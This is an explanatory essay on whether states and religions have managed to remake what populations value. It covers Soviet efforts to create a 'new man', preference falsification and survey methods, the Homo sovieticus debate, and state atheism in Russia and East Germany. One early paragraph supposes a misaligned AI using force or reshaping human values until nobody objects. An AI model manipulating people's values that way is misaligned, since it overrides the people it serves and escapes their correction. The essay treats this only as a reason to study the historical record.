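# How well have states and religions succeeded in remaking what populations value?

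## What counts as remaking a population's values, and how can anyone tell whether it worked?

Governments and religious bodies have often tried to change what whole populations believe, want and consider right. A deliberate, organised effort to do this is a value-remaking project. Many other things also change values, such as television and the contraceptive pill, but they don't count because nobody ran them as programmes to make people better.

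The most ambitious projects date from the twentieth century. Bolshevik leaders expected socialism to produce a "new man", selfless, hard-working and free of religion, and the Soviet state tried to create him through schools, youth leagues and newspapers. State atheism, the official effort to end religious belief, was part of that programme and spread to other communist countries; Albania banned religion in 1967. Many regimes relied on indoctrination, the systematic teaching of one doctrine, mainly to the young, with rival views excluded. Propaganda, mass communication by a ruling body to change attitudes or behaviour, also reaches adults. Mass religious conversion is far older and includes the Christianisation of the Roman Empire and of Spanish America. Re-education is an organised attempt to change the beliefs of people in custody or under occupation, as in China's thought-reform camps,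 North American boarding schools for Indigenous children and the Allied programme in Germany after 1945.

The record also bears on artificial intelligence. Some people fear that a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend, might use force or might change what people want until nobody objected. A ruler with an obedient AI could also try to change what people want. States and churches have tried to do this for centuries with schools, sermons, radio and prisons, and how far they succeeded is some of the best evidence on how easily human values can be changed.

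Whether the projects worked depends on what counts as success. The weakest standard is compliance, which means that people do or say what the authorities demand, whatever they privately think. Internalisation is stricter, because it requires people to hold the demanded belief or value as their own. Persistence means that an instilled value survives after the pressure behind it has ended. Transmission means that parents, peers, schools or churches pass values on to children, without which even a sincere and lasting conversion ends when the converts die.

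A government could achieve nearly perfect compliance without changing what people value. Suppose it wants citizens to find private trade shameful, so it shuts the markets and makes every workplace recite a weekly pledge against profiteering. After five years, 98 per cent of adults recite the pledge, but in the evenings they still swap eggs for shoe leather and feel no shame. Their children know the pledge by heart, but they have also learned at home what a fair price for eggs is. When the government falls, the recitals stop within a week and the market stalls return within a month.

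An attempt to remake values can fail with parents but succeed with their children. Parents who keep their faith but never mention it at home, for safety, may raise children who have none. In *Varieties of Indoctrination*, the political scientists Neundorf, Nazrullaeva and colleagues describe the ultimate aim of indoctrination as a commitment strong enough to survive bad times, but they add that citizens also learn which beliefs to display in public, and how. A government that mainly wants public order may be content with that outward compliance.

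### Why answers given under a dictatorship mislead

Compliance is easy to observe, for example by counting the portraits on people's walls. It is harder to tell whether people have internalised the values. The obvious method is to ask them, but this works worst in the places where we would most like to know.

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for people publicly stating views they do not privately hold because the truth could harm them. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes his definition of a private preference as what a person "would express in the absence of social pressures", while a public preference is the one the person conveys to others. Kuran used the idea in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) to explain why revolutions come as a surprise. *Now out of Never* (1991) argued that East Europeans who hid their dislike of communist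 rule misled everyone, including themselves, about its strength. Some of these governments ran opinion polls but kept the results secret. *Now out of Never* records that every issue of Czechoslovakia's official bulletin on public opinion warned pollsters not to show it even to friends. Keeping the results secret does little to make people answer honestly when a government pollster interviews them at home.

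*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) gives four conditions that must all hold before one should expect people to misreport. The respondent has some person or organisation in mind, believes it could find out the answer, believes it prefers a particular answer, and expects to suffer for giving a different one. A citizen answering a stranger's questions about the ruling party can often meet all four conditions.

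Researchers can partly correct for people hiding their views by using a list experiment. In *The shadow of social desirability bias*, Li, Lü and colleagues (2026) analysed one from a 2015 national survey in China. Interviewers asked one random group how many of four kinds of people they trusted (doctors, scientists, teachers and lawyers). Another group heard the same list with county or district officials added. Nobody had to say which ones they trusted, and the difference between the two groups' average counts gives the share who trust officials, which was 23.4 per cent. In a separate survey a year earlier that asked directly, the share was 37.8 per cent. Some of the difference between the surveys may come from the format, because the direct question used a scale from 0 to 10 and the researchers had to choose a cut-off for trust.

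Falsified answers can distort correlations as well as inflate totals. In the direct survey, people with health insurance or a pension trusted officials more, but Li and colleagues found no such link in the list data. The direct survey alone would therefore suggest, wrongly, that welfare increases loyalty. They also argue that the direction of such errors can't be predicted, since studies disagree about who falsifies. Robinson and Tannenberg (2018) warn in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* that comparisons between countries are also misleading if citizens of one kind of regime falsify more than citizens of another.

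Not everyone under a dictatorship lies to pollsters. Blair and colleagues pooled 30 years of list experiments on many topics and found that the distortion in survey answers is typically below 10 percentage points. The distortion is larger for support for authoritarian regimes. People overstated it by an average of 14.2 points across 21 studies, according to the article's *Errata*, and a further study would have about an even chance of landing between 4.5 and 23.9. List experiments can also overcorrect. In *Is Putin's popularity (still) real*, Gehlbach, Frye and colleagues report list experiments run in Russia between late 2020 and mid-2022. Taken at face value, the results made Vladimir Putin 10 to 20 points less popular than the polls did. But placebo lists, which test the method itself, suggested that the format was artificially lowering the estimates. On balance, the researchers think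 Putin was roughly as popular as the polls indicated.

A high approval rating from a dictatorship is therefore weak evidence of belief, and it doesn't prove fear either. Kuran also argues in *Now out of Never* that preference falsification distorts public discussion, which then shapes what people privately come to want. If so, compliance can turn into internalisation over time, because people who never hear an objection may stop having one.

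### Did the project cause the change?

Even if people answered honestly, it would still be unclear what had caused their beliefs. Suppose most citizens of a communist state sincerely disbelieve in God. Perhaps the state persuaded them, or perhaps they moved to the city, got a flat and a television, and would have stopped going to church under any government.

One approach is to compare cohorts, groups of people born in the same years who lived under the same regime at the same age. If a government rewrote its schoolbooks in 1950 and the new books worked, people who started school in 1951 should have different values from those who left in 1949. But the two groups also differ in age. If a survey finds that older people are more devout than younger people, the reason may be that the older group missed atheist schooling, or that people become more devout as they age.

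Repeating the survey over the years helps less than one would hope. Birth year equals survey year minus age, so the three cannot vary independently, and *Methodological insights in Bayesian Age-Period-Cohort analysis* (2025) explains that infinitely many combinations of age, period and cohort effects then fit the same data. Here "period" means whatever affects everyone in a given calendar year. Take a population in which belief in God drops by half a percentage point with each later birth year, and nothing else matters. Now take another in which birth year is irrelevant, but belief rises half a point with every year of age and falls half a point with every calendar year. Algebraically these are the same:

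−0.5 × birth year = 0.5 × age − 0.5 × calendar year

Every survey would give identical results in both populations, but their futures could differ a great deal. If police pressure drives the yearly decline in the second population and that pressure ends, belief there will start to rise as people age, while in the first population it won't.

Analysts can get an answer by assuming, for instance, that two neighbouring age groups do not differ, but the assumption changes the estimates. *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) shows that the problem affects only the straight-line part of each trend, and that researchers can easily separate age, period and cohort effects in the rest. A sharp break between adjacent birth years, at the point where the schools changed, is therefore much better evidence than a smooth decline over several generations.

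Researchers can also use natural experiments, in which historical accidents exposed similar people to different conditions, and compare those people's later attitudes. The most famous is the division of Germany after 1945, when armies drew the border and one nation lived under two systems for four decades. But the groups in such experiments are rarely fully comparable. East and West Germans may have differed before the split, and millions of people left East Germany, presumably those who were less happy with it. Even when the groups are comparable, many conditions differ at once. East Germans had different schools, but also different police, wages and newspapers, and a comparison across the border can't show which of these caused a difference in attitudes.

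When a reform reaches some regions before others, researchers can separate its effect from other influences. China introduced new textbooks province by province between 2004 and 2010, explicitly to shape young people's ideology. For *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues surveyed 2,000 students at Peking University from provinces that had switched at different times. They used a method called difference in differences. For example, agreement with an official view might rise from 50 to 60 per cent in a province between the last class with the old books and the first with the new, and from 45 to 49 per cent over the same years in a province that keeps the old books. The estimated effect of the new books is the difference between the two rises, which is six percentage points.

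Attributing those six points to the books assumes parallel trends, meaning that the average gap between the two provinces would have stayed constant without the reform. If the first province was already pulling ahead, at least some of the six points would have appeared without the books. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) describes the assumption as untestable when the reform arrives everywhere at one time, and partly testable in some cases where regions adopt it at different times. *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) develops one alternative, which projects the earlier drift forward instead of assuming a constant gap. That requires several years of data from before the reform, which the earliest regions to adopt it often lack.

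Even if the assumption holds, the method measures only the effect of one set of textbooks compared with another, because whatever all the provinces share, such as censorship and one-party rule, cancels out. That effect may be small in a country where indoctrination as a whole is powerful, or large where it is weak. Dishonest answers don't necessarily cancel out. Li and colleagues found suggestive evidence that difference in differences reduces the bias from them, provided that people's tendency to give them meets the method's assumptions. A new textbook may not meet that condition, since pupils may learn from it what to tell a pollster.

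Surveying people after a regime falls removes their fear of its police, and it is the only direct way to observe whether the values it taught persist. In East Germany, the Allensbach Institute was already surveying political opinion in February and March 1990, and it included a question from Kuran. But once the old creed is in disgrace, people have reasons to falsify their views in the other direction. They also misremember, and tend to think afterwards that they had seen the outcome coming. The collapse is itself a huge event that often brings unemployment, so a fondness for the old values in 1995 might be left over from school or a reaction to losing a job. Without a trustworthy survey from before the fall, nobody can tell whether a missing belief faded or never existed.

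### Measuring what regimes put in

All these designs require data on who received how much pressure, and when. Researchers long had to assemble this country by country. Neundorf and colleagues' Varieties of Indoctrination dataset (V-Indoc) now covers 160 countries from 1945 to 2021. It draws on 760 country experts who answered 27 questions about schools and the media, year by year. The team uses "indoctrination" more broadly than usual, to mean a deliberate effort by any regime, including a democracy, to raise citizens who support its principles.

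The dataset measures a state's capacity to indoctrinate, which the team calls "potential", separately from the content the state teaches. In education, capacity depends on how far the state controls teachers (whether it can fire them for their politics and whether they can depart from the curriculum), whether it centralises curricula and textbooks, and how much effort goes into political education. Content has two scales, one running from authoritarian to democratic and the other measuring patriotism. Capacity and authoritarian content need not go together. North Korea scored 0.932 out of 1 on capacity in 2021, but Norway, which teaches democracy through a fairly centralised system, scored 0.566, above the world average and above many autocracies.

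This is very useful for dating the pressure on each generation. Russia's capacity score stays high from 1945 until the late 1980s, drops sharply after the Soviet collapse and begins to recover in the 2000s, so a researcher can estimate what a Russian born in 1950 or 1985 experienced at school. The scores are still expert judgements. Five experts rate the typical country-year, but some country-years have only one. An expert may also rate a dictatorship high out of habit, and the team's statistical model can only partly correct for this.

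Capacity and content are inputs, so they don't measure success. Neundorf and colleagues say that researchers have scarcely tested whether indoctrination works. They assume that stricter control makes it more effective, which is reasonable but still an assumption. In the working-paper version, *Varieties of Indoctrination (V-Indoc)* (2023), they allow that a regime may have the capacity and not use it, or may try and fail. The article itself cites two researchers who examined Argentine pupils' notebooks from the 1970s, when schooling was highly centralised, and found that teachers had generally dropped some of the official themes and added material of their own.

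## Did the Soviet Union produce a "new man"?

In Karl Marx's theory, what people believe follows from how they live and work, so a revolution that changed those conditions would change the people too, without anyone having to set out to improve them. His collaborator Friedrich Engels pointed to peasants who had become quite different people after going to work in big industry. In *Bolshevik engineering of the "New Man" in the early Soviet period*, the historian Olga Porshneva quotes his prediction that communal production would require "an entirely different kind of human material".

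Russia in 1917 did not fit the theory, because it had little industry and most of its people were peasants. The Bolsheviks took over the banks and factories anyway and expected behaviour to change accordingly. As Etkind describes in *Psychological Culture*, they quickly discovered that this was not enough to change old habits. Lenin's answer was that people left to themselves reached only a "spontaneous" understanding of the world, which the party had to replace with a "conscious" one. He didn't expect this to happen soon, and wrote in 1920 that trying to produce the fully developed communist person straight away would be like teaching higher mathematics to a four-year-old.

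Bolsheviks disagreed about how to create the new man. Alexander Bogdanov wanted workers to build their own culture before the revolution and to shape themselves freely. *The Concept of the "New Soviet Man" and Its Short History* (Soboleva, 2017) traces how he lost the argument. Under Stalin the theoretical debate stopped, and the party defined the new man in its resolutions and in the press.

According to Soboleva, by 1928 the new man or woman had to be a committed Marxist, an internationalist and a collectivist, active in public life, educated, skilled, healthy and ready for self-sacrifice for the sake of future generations. Etkind adds traits stressed in the Stalin years, when the new man was supposed to love work for its own sake, welcome any assignment from the party and keep his sexual appetite to a minimum so as not to waste energy. Nobody could fully meet this standard, but researchers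 can check some of it, such as whether Soviet citizens came to respect manual labour or to put the collective before the individual.

### How the party went about it

The party began with schools. Its 1919 programme gave them the task of "educating a generation capable of decisively establishing communism". Psychologists were in great demand in the 1920s, and by 1922 Moscow alone had more than twenty institutions devoted to psychology and teaching. Their theories differed, but they agreed that human nature was malleable. In 1936 the party rejected the leading approach, pedology, and turned to the methods of Anton Makarenko, a teacher who had run colonies for homeless and delinquent children. Makarenko organised the children into work detachments and made each detachment answer for its members. He wanted to form whatever qualities were "necessary for the Soviet state". Such a collective resembled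 an army unit or a work team, and Etkind notes that families and groups of friends did not count as collectives.

Outside lessons, children joined the Pioneers and then the Komsomol, the party's youth league, which took members from 14 to 28. Adults took part in collective life at work, through trade-union meetings, volunteer patrols and comrades' courts, in which colleagues judged one another's minor offences. Public self-criticism required people to describe their own failings in front of the group. Anyone applying to the party, the Komsomol, a university or a government office also had to write an *avtobiografiya*, a short account of their life that centred on how their character had developed. They presented it aloud, then submitted a new version at intervals for the rest of their lives. People therefore learned that they could revise their account of their past as their political understanding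 improved.

The party also taught by example. Newspapers celebrated Pavlik Morozov, a boy who had supposedly denounced his own father, and Alexei Stakhanov, a miner who cut many times his quota of coal in one shift. Novels supplied more heroes. Soboleva argues that the new man of this period was mainly a set of such figures for people to copy, and that officials never developed the idea into a systematic doctrine.

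The party also changed what it wanted from people. In 1923 Leon Trotsky wanted fighters who would carry on the revolution. In 1928 Mikhail Kalinin, the Soviet head of state, told the Komsomol that hatred of bourgeois life had been the main lesson so far, and that the first task now was respect for knowledge and work. In 1961 Nikita Khrushchev announced that the various nationalities had become a single "Soviet people" with shared characteristics, which made the project sound finished. Under Leonid Brezhnev, who led the country from 1964 to 1982, the government asked for less. Brian Silver, in a chapter of Millar's *Politics, Work and Daily Life in the USSR* (1984), cites the view that Brezhnev offered citizens physical security and a private life in return for political conformity, which would mean the government had largely settled for compliance.

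### Diaries of the 1930s

Some people tried to turn themselves into the new man, and some of them recorded the effort in diaries. In *Working, Struggling, Becoming*, the historian Jochen Hellbeck (2001) studied diaries from the 1930s by workers, peasants, students, housewives and writers. Officials had assigned only a few of these diaries. Most diarists wrote on their own initiative, and they often complained that nobody had given them proper instructions for self-transformation.

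In November 1930 the coal miner Vladimir Molodtsov recorded a conflict between his "ideology", which had mobilised him to catch up with the production plan, and his "psychology", which kept pulling him home. He had dreamt about his mother two nights running. He decided that his ideology would have to raise his psychology. Anatoly Ulyanov, a Moscow worker, scolded himself for filling his diary with nonsense about women instead of heroic truth, and concluded that his life was petty. Tikhon Puzanov's peasant family could not meet its grain quota and faced expropriation, yet he joined raids on other households that had stayed out of the collective farm. He insisted in his diary that he was not doing it to save himself.

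Even diarists hostile to the regime could share its standards. The Leningrad worker and student Arkady Mankov wrote only about misery and called Soviet society "purely capitalist". He wanted the end to exploitation that Marx had promised.

The fullest case is Stepan Podlubnyi, whom Hellbeck discusses in a later essay. The state had deported his father as a kulak, a supposedly rich and exploitative peasant, and the teenage Stepan fled from Ukraine to Moscow, where he hid his origins. He believed that he had inherited a kulak psychology and tried to get rid of it through his diary. He sounded enough like a devoted worker that the secret police recruited him to find hidden class enemies, although he was one himself by their definition. In December 1937 they arrested his barely literate mother as a Trotskyist. By 1938 he was calling Stalin "our Russian Nero", but he still judged himself by the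 Soviet ideal. He wrote that a life without goals was like an animal's, and he blamed his failure on a damaged will.

Podlubnyi was probably not feigning belief in his diary to satisfy the police, since he knew that parts of it could ruin him. The diary is good evidence that someone with good reason to hate the regime could sincerely adopt its idea of a worthwhile person, and keep that idea long after losing faith in the leaders.

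The diaries can't show how common this was. Hellbeck left out diaries that were not about the self, where a lack of interest in self-transformation would be easiest to see. Secret policemen looked for diaries when they searched apartments, and *Journals of the Purge Years*, a review of Hellbeck's work, points out that many diarists surely burned theirs. Critical diaries were the most dangerous to keep, so they probably survived less often. Hellbeck warns that no diary gives direct access to what its writer experienced, because people describe themselves in the language of their time.

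### What refugees and emigrants told American researchers

The Second World War left many Soviet citizens in western Europe, where they could be interviewed outside the reach of their government. Harvard researchers funded by the US Air Force conducted the first large body of such interviews in 1950 and 1951, with people who had decided not to go home. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Research Center Studies Soviet Social System* (1953), they interviewed more than 600 people, and over 2,800 filled out questionnaires. According to Kluckhohn and Bahry's *Harvard Project on the Soviet Social System, 1950-1951* (1990), the researchers used quotas for the long life-history interviews. They aimed for equal numbers of men and women, and equal numbers from each of eight occupational groups and five age groups, with preference for those who had left most recently.

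Alex Inkeles and Raymond Bauer published the main results in *The Soviet Citizen* (1959). They separated attitudes to the regime (the leaders and the institutions that ran daily affairs) from attitudes to the system (the basic arrangement of state and society). Many refugees loathed the regime, and the book covers their views on whether the Bolshevik leaders should be put to death (MIT Libraries, 2011). But most wanted to keep much of the system. They approved of state ownership of heavy industry and state welfare, but rejected the collective farms, complaining of low pay, long hours and harsh conditions. A bookkeeper from Rostov would have left the mines, railways and large factories to the state, leased out the smaller factories or handed them to cooperatives, and given the land back to individual farmers. A woman from a collective farm near Poltava said essentially the same. The refugees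 had now seen Western political freedom but did not want to copy it wholesale, preferring a kinder state that kept some controls.

These refugees were not a representative sample. Joseph Berliner, an economist who worked on the project, warned that the share of them who accepted Soviet norms could not be used to estimate the share in the Soviet population. They also hoped to stay in the West and had reason to please their American interviewers. Both biases should have made their answers more anti-Soviet, so support for state industry and welfare was probably stronger among people still in the Soviet Union. The oldest refugees were the least keen on state control, which is evidence against the idea that this support was a habit left over from relying on the tsar's government.

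Hellbeck also reports that 15 per cent of the refugees constantly used Marxist dialectic to explain and predict events. The interviewers suspected that the true figure was much higher, because refugees feared that sounding like Marxists would hurt their chances of entering the United States. In a radio talk, *People under communism; Loyalty of the Soviet people*, Harvard's Merle Fainsod drew on hundreds of refugee interviews to reject both the official picture of a devoted population and the opposite picture of one held down only by terror.

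The Harvard team also found that the young and well educated viewed the Soviet system more favourably than other groups did, while older and less educated people were the most critical. This was encouraging for the party, because the first group would grow each year and the second would shrink.

Thirty years later the pattern had reversed. The Soviet Interview Project, which Millar led, sampled adults who had arrived in the United States between 1979 and 1982. It completed 2,793 interviews, most of them in 1983, with a response rate of 79 per cent. It asked people about their last normal period in the Soviet Union, before plans to emigrate disrupted their lives. The young and educated were the most critical, even though by their own account they were getting more than their share of the material benefits.

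Silver's chapter explains why this result is such strong evidence against the new man. More educated people should have been more loyal, because they had spent longer under official teaching, the schools had tended to promote conformists, and a diploma led to a good job, which ought to have made its holder grateful. Instead, support for state control of the economy and for state power over individual rights fell with each step up in education, even within primary and secondary school.

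Most of the 1983 respondents were Jewish and all had left the country, so the reversal since the Harvard interviews could partly reflect a change in who emigrated. Donna Bahry, another contributor, checked whether those who identified most strongly as Jewish answered differently. They did on ethnic questions, but not on general social and political ones. This makes ethnic bias a less likely explanation, but emigrants of every background may still have differed from the people who stayed.

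Censorship may have worked against the government. Older emigrants called the Stalin era the worst period of Soviet history and tended to forgive the failings of the 1970s by comparison. Younger ones called the Brezhnev years the worst. Millar suggests that they had learned a sanitised history of Stalinism at school, so they had no reason to be thankful it was over.

The survey also allows a rough check of the traits on the party's list. Despite decades of praise for manual labour, the emigrants gave the highest prestige to lawyers, doctors, writers and professors. Millar reports widespread "time theft", the use of working hours for personal purposes, which does not suggest a love of work for its own sake. But every group in the sample strongly favoured both public medical care and private farming, much as the wartime refugees had favoured state welfare and disliked the collective farms.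 In June 1992, after the Soviet collapse, 82 per cent of Russians in one survey still wanted heavy industry wholly or mainly in state hands. Soviet citizens seem to have adopted the parts of socialism that they thought served them.

Membership figures would have made the Soviet effort look much more successful, but they were a poor guide to loyalty. Nearly three-quarters of those born after 1925 had joined the Komsomol in their youth, compared with only a small percentage of the older generations. Yet these younger generations were about twice as likely as their elders to join unofficial study groups, pass on banned literature or take part in strikes and protests. Some of their official activities were more than ritual. Among people who regularly attended workplace commissions, 54 per cent said that members like themselves could influence what the commission did.

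### The dispute over *Homo sovieticus*

Alexander Zinoviev's novel *Homo Sovieticus* (1981) made the term in its title famous. Writers have since used it for a person who depends on the authorities, avoids initiative and responsibility, conforms out of fear and doesn't care about common property. This is nearly the opposite of the new man, but the term also implies that Soviet institutions had produced a distinct type of person.

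The sociologist Yuri Levada turned this idea into a research programme, which his colleague Lev Gudkov described in an interview with the journalist Maxim Trudolyubov for the Kennan Institute. Levada theorised that the Soviet order rested on a personality that its institutions had formed, most fully in people born between about 1917 and 1928. He expected that younger people would not inherit it and that the order would fall apart as that generation died. By Gudkov's account, Levada's team began surveying the public in February 1989, after the authorities relaxed their restrictions. It published its portrait of the "simple Soviet man" in 1993. Over the following thirty years, the pollsters ran some 4,500 to 5,000 surveys of about a hundred questions each.

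The order did collapse, but the Soviet man still appeared in later surveys, and Levada admitted that his prediction had failed. Gudkov, who later directed the polling organisation that bears Levada's name, concludes that the type reproduces itself. He calls it a construct that no real person fits exactly, but estimates that it roughly describes 30 to 40 per cent of Russians and that 60 per cent show some of its features. In a 2019 poll, 70 per cent said that Stalin had played a positive role in history. Critics complained that one question on Stalin mentioned his "achievements", but Gudkov says that a version without the word produced the same answers.

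The political scientist Gulnaz Sharafutdinova argues in a Kennan Institute essay for dropping the concept. She objects that it depends on a 1950s theory, which scholars have long since abandoned, that people simply absorb the values of the system around them. She also argues that the concept shifts blame from Russia's elites to the masses, and that its reasoning is circular, since the system is said to create the person who then sustains it.

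The charge about elites concerns the concept's political effects, and a theory can be convenient for the powerful and still be true. Circularity is a more serious problem, and Gudkov partly concedes it when he says one can't tell cause from effect here. If pollsters infer a submissive character from submissive answers, they can't use that character to explain the answers. They would need independent evidence of it, or at least the same measurements from countries that never had communist rule. Gudkov does mention similar findings from Poland and East Germany before the collapse, which support his point that the type isn't peculiarly Russian. But both places and Russia went on to have very different politics, so the type can't have determined what came next.

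Some of Gudkov's own figures support the critics. In 2018, when the government raised the retirement age, 90 per cent of Russians opposed the change and 53 per cent said they were ready to protest. The police then arrested the organisers and detained hundreds of opposition volunteers. A year later about 25 per cent were ready to protest. People's estimate of the risk explains such a fast change better than a lifelong Soviet character does. Gudkov replies that his interviewees don't talk about fear of police violence, and that keeping out of politics has become a reflex. That may be so, but frightened people have good reason not to tell a pollster. He also attributes Stalin's popularity to what schools, media and politicians teach now. If he is right, the admiration is at least partly new, which makes it weaker evidence of what Soviet institutions left behind.

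Kuran's account of preference falsification predicts double-thinking, the trait that Levada's school stresses most, wherever people risk suffering for being honest. Zinoviev himself called *Homo sovieticus* a product of adaptation to particular conditions, and said that nobody could understand it outside them. On this evidence, the critics are mostly right that *Homo sovieticus* is sensible behaviour under an oppressive government, mistaken for a type of person.

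Circumstances do not explain everything, however. Bahry found that emigrants born between 1910 and 1918, who were in their late teens and twenties during Stalin's Great Purge of the late 1930s, were unusually cautious. Forty years later they took fewer political risks than either older or younger people, even after she allowed for differences in education, sex and income. The comparison with the older group is weak because it had only 34 members, but the next younger generation had 301. All of them had lived under the same government and police in the 1970s, so the difference probably came from what they had gone through when they were young. The Soviet system did shape people, though often not into the fighters and enthusiasts it wanted.

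## Why did state atheism fade in Russia and last in East Germany?

The communist "new man" was supposed to live without religion. Researchers can check this more easily than his selflessness or his love of work, because churches record baptisms. The Soviet Union and East Germany both tried to end religious belief. Since the two governments fell, most Russians have come to call themselves Orthodox Christians, while eastern Germany has stayed one of the least religious places in the world. But the two populations looked surprisingly similar around 1990, and both still rarely go to church, so the later difference is not enough to show that state atheism failed in Russia and succeeded in East Germany.

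### The Soviet campaign against religion

The Russian Orthodox Church had been an arm of the state under the tsars, and the Bolsheviks treated it as an enemy from the start. During the civil war that followed the 1917 revolution, they seized church property and often killed priests, monks and nuns, although some of the violence came from bands of deserters who merely called themselves Bolsheviks. More systematic persecution began in the 1930s. According to Froese's *Forced Secularization in Soviet Russia*, the number of working Orthodox churches fell from 54,000 in 1914 to 39,000 in 1928 and 4,200 in 1941. The government suspended the campaign during the war with Germany, and by 1945 the number had risen to 16,000. Khrushchev renewed the pressure in 1959, and by 1966 it had fallen to 7,500.

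The state-funded League of Militant Atheists was responsible for persuasion and planned to make the whole society secular by 1937. It reported 87,000 members in 1926 and 5.67 million in 1932. The Communist Party had fewer than 1.8 million full members at the time, and Froese doubts that the League had really recruited three times as many. About half the League's members lived in Moscow or Leningrad, while most Soviet citizens lived in villages. The League planned a million local cells to reach the villagers, but it never had enough people or organisation to set them up.

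Schools worked atheism into unrelated subjects. One Russian grammar book had pupils recite answers saying that a mullah reads prayers he doesn't understand and gets money for it. For homework, children sometimes had to try to convert a relative to atheism. The League told villagers that kissing icons was spreading syphilis. To keep people from Sunday services, the government replaced the seven-day week with five working days and a day off. When people kept skipping work on religious feast days, it created state holidays on the same dates. It later offered secular weddings, where robed officials married couples by candlelight in front of an altar covered in Soviet symbols.

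### The census of 1937

Stalin edited the questions for the 1937 census himself, and Russian historians cited in Corley's *Believers' Responses to the 1937 and 1939 Soviet Censuses* (1994) credit him with adding the one about religion. Officials put that question to everyone aged 16 or over, with instructions to record each person's current belief and ignore any faith to which the family had officially belonged under the tsars. On census day, which was also Orthodox Christmas Eve, *Pravda* predicted that the number of religious people would be "very insignificant".

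In the census, 55.3 million people said they were believers, 42.2 million said they were not, and 0.9 million gave no answer. The government suppressed the results, removed the head of the census in May and annulled the whole count in September. The answers on religion were embarrassing, and the totals also exposed how many people had died under Stalin. The atheist organisations were purged for their poor performance. A replacement census in 1939 left the question out, but some villagers answered it anyway by giving their citizenship as "Christian, Orthodox". No later Soviet census asked about religion.

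People did not answer the 1937 question anonymously. They heard rumours that believers would pay extra taxes, lose their place on the collective farm or face deportation, and some hid until the officials had gone. Another rumour, that the government would have to open churches if enough people registered as believers, gave people a reason to exaggerate. Corley judges that the totals reflect actual belief reasonably well. If they are wrong, they probably understate it, because people feared much worse consequences if they said they believed than if they said they did not.

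By the regime's own standard this was a failure, because after twenty years of closures, killings and atheist lessons, 56 per cent of adults told a government official that they believed. But it was also a large fall from 1900, when, Froese notes, nearly everyone in the same territory counted as religious. Part of the difference comes from the measurement, because the older figures record official affiliation, and a peasant who privately did not believe would still have been recorded as Orthodox. But this can hardly account for all of the 42 million people who now said they did not believe.

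The age pattern looked much better for the government. Believers made up 93 per cent of people aged 70 and over, 78 per cent of those in their fifties, 52 per cent of those in their thirties and 35 per cent of those aged 16 to 19. The youngest group was born around the time of the revolution and had attended only Soviet schools.

A single census cannot show whether the schools were responsible or whether these young people would grow more devout with age. They also had careers to protect, so they may have been more willing to deny a belief they held.

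In the 1960s Soviet researchers surveyed 60,000 people in the Voronezh region and classed only 22 per cent as religious. Froese distrusts this figure because the researchers also classed 12 per cent of the sample as "active atheists". Across the country, that share would have meant some 29 million people spreading atheism, but the League's successor, the Knowledge Society, had only 1.8 million members. The figure for 1991 is harder to dismiss. With the Soviet Union close to collapse, 61 per cent of Russian adults still told interviewers that they had no religion, according to Pew Research Center's *Russians Return to Religion, But Not to Church* (2014).

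By then the teenagers of 1937 were in their seventies. If each generation had become religious as it aged, the share of religious people should not have fallen so far. Much of the gap between young and old in 1937 was therefore probably a lasting difference between generations. The comparison is rough, because the 1937 census covered the whole Soviet Union and asked about belief, while the 1991 survey covered only Russia and asked about affiliation.

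### What came back after 1991

Between 1991 and 2008 the share of Russians with no religion fell from 61 to 18 per cent, and the Orthodox share rose from 31 to 72 per cent. Pew Research Center's *9 key findings about religion and politics in Central and Eastern Europe* reports a similar rise in Orthodox identification, from 37 per cent in 1991 to 71 per cent in 2015–16.

Some Soviet citizens certainly hid their faith, and Froese, applying Kuran's idea of preference falsification, suggests that the revival shows how many did. But people who had been secretly devout for decades would presumably have gone to church once it was safe, and few Russians did. Pew Research Center's *Religious Belief and National Belonging in Central and Eastern Europe* cites surveys in which 11 per cent of religiously affiliated Russians attended services at least monthly in 1993, and 12 per cent in 2007. In 2015–16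 only 7 per cent of all Russians attended weekly, and 17 per cent prayed daily.

Much of Russia's return to religion was a return to national identity. Most Russians told Pew that being Orthodox is important to being "truly Russian", including about a quarter of Muslims and about a quarter of people with no religion. Half of all Russians wanted the state to fund the church, about seven times the share who attended services weekly.

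Low church attendance does not prove an absence of faith, though. Froese notes that attendance in Russia was already low by European standards under the tsars. Greeks, who never lived under communism, also combine a strong Orthodox identity with relatively little religious practice. And most Russians now say that they believe in God, which goes beyond treating Orthodoxy as a national label. Religious identity returned for most Russians and belief for many, but regular worship returned for very few.

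Even Orthodox identity has weakened lately. The Pillar's *Survey* (2026) reports a poll of 1,501 adults in which 65 per cent identified as Orthodox, down from 78 per cent fifteen years earlier. Among the Orthodox, the share who never attend services rose from 28 to 32 per cent, but the share who take communion at least monthly rose from 2 to 5 per cent. Elena Prutskova, a researcher at the Orthodox university that commissioned the poll, distinguishes a highly committed core from a broader group for whom Orthodoxy is part of ethnic identity. That might explain why a priest in Ulyanovsk dismissed the poll, saying that his own congregation was growing.

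### How East Germany emptied its churches

In 1950 both halves of Germany were overwhelmingly Christian, and only 7.6 per cent of people in the East and 3.7 per cent in the West had no religion. By 1990 those shares had risen to 69.3 per cent in the East and 11 to 12 per cent in the West. In *Can the State Accelerate the Secular Transition?*, Stolz, Pollack and De Graaf treat the division as a natural experiment and trace how the East changed so fast.

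The East German government penalized Christians for their faith, putting their careers and their children's education at risk. Schools phased out religious instruction from 1946, and the churches moved it to their own premises. Pupils spent their mornings in lessons steeped in socialist ideology, then had activities with the Pioneers or, from the age of 14, the Free German Youth, which left little time for anyone else to teach them. Adults responded to the penalties by leaving the churches, at a rate that rose steeply in the 1950s and peaked near the end of the decade.

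The party also set out to replace confirmation, which Protestant children traditionally went through at 14, around Easter. In 1954 it introduced the *Jugendweihe*, a secular coming-of-age ceremony for the same age and season. After a year of instruction, children pledged allegiance to the state and the party in a public building, in front of their families, and received a book. From then on people addressed them with the formal *Sie*, and many got their first glass of alcohol. Few families were interested until 1958, when the party pressed them hard at school, at work and in leisure organisations. Officials ridiculed those who refused and often kept them out of higher education. The share of 14-year-olds taking part reached 74 per cent in 1958 and 99 per cent by 1960. Confirmations fell from around 80 per cent of the age group in the early 1950s to 33 per cent in 1958.

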